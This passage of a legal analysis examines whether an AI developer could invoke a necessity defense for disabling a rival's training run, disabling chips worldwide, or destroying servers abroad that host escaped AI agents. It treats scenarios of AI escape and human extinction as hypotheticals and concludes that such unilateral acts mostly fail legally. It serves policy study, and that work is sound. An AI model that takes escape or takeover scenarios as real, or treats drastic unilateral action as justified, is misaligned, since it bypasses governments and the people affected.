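If each of these six facts independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only about 26 percent. A California jury could still accept each one as more likely than not, because jurors don't normally multiply the probabilities, but a company deciding whether to act should.

Even under these assumptions, the developer's earlier preparations may have been criminal, which remains a problem for the defense. The defense is most plausible if the developer could stop the run with something it already had for lawful reasons. For example, it might rent computers to the rival and be able to cut off the rival's access. That would break a contract, and perhaps a court order, but it is much closer to turning off one's own equipment than to sabotage.

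### Disabling chips worldwide

Disabling advanced chips around the world fails nearly every element of the necessity defense. The developer could have gone to governments during its long preparations, and it could not check every chip for a link to a hospital or power supply. If it disabled 100,000 separate systems, for example, and each shutdown had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a death, it should expect about ten deaths.

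Suppose the developer somehow knew that an AI system would kill everyone within days, that the system needed these chips, and that no government could stop it. Under the Model Penal Code, the ten deaths would weigh very little against 8 billion, and a court might find the attack justified despite the earlier preparations. If the attack could spare every hospital and power station, most people would probably think it was right. English murder law and German constitutional principles would still be obstacles to a necessity defense if the developer knew the attack would kill innocent people.

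A developer probably could not know all this while every government remained unable to act. A danger obvious enough to justify the attack would give governments a strong reason to order a shutdown themselves. If the danger were obvious only to the developer, a court would be judging one company's forecast, and the more drastic the act, the less likely a jury is to find it reasonable to rely on that forecast.

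### When the act reaches another country

A developer can commit a crime in another country from its own office, because countries commonly prosecute people who cause harm on their territory from abroad. Britain's Computer Misuse Act can apply to someone in California who breaks into a computer in Manchester, and a British court would then apply English rules on necessity. Even if Congress authorized a company to disable escaped agents, the company would be protected only under American law. The problem can arise even when a developer targets a single server, because an agent that escapes in California may end up on a machine in Frankfurt.

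International law also has a plea of necessity, but only states can invoke it. It appears in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, illustrates it with an imaginary attack on a Norwegian gas pipeline. Malware is causing pressure changes that will probably burst the pipe within hours, and specialists trace it to a server near Moscow. Norway could plead necessity for destroying the server without first proving that Russia was behind the attack.

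The same reasoning could cover an escaped AI agent that no government controls. But Article 25 concerns what one state owes another. It would not give a company a defense in a criminal trial, so a developer whose agent was threatening the pipeline would have to take its evidence to the Norwegian government.

A state that pleads necessity also faces strict conditions. Its act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril," and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states affected or of the international community. Norway, Germany, Japan and several other countries accept that the plea can apply to cyber emergencies, although Sweden expects this to be rare. While the Commission was drafting the article, Britain warned that the plea would be open to "very serious abuse."

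If the U.S. government itself disabled chips worldwide, it would struggle to meet these conditions. Lahmann notes that states increasingly regard functioning critical infrastructure as an essential interest, and the attack could damage that infrastructure in dozens of countries. Article 25 also bars a state from invoking necessity if it contributed to the emergency. Lahmann argues that a state might count as contributing if it failed to keep the computer systems on its territory reasonably secure. Other governments could use that argument against the United States if the dangerous AI system had escaped from an American company that the U.S. government had left largely to police itself.
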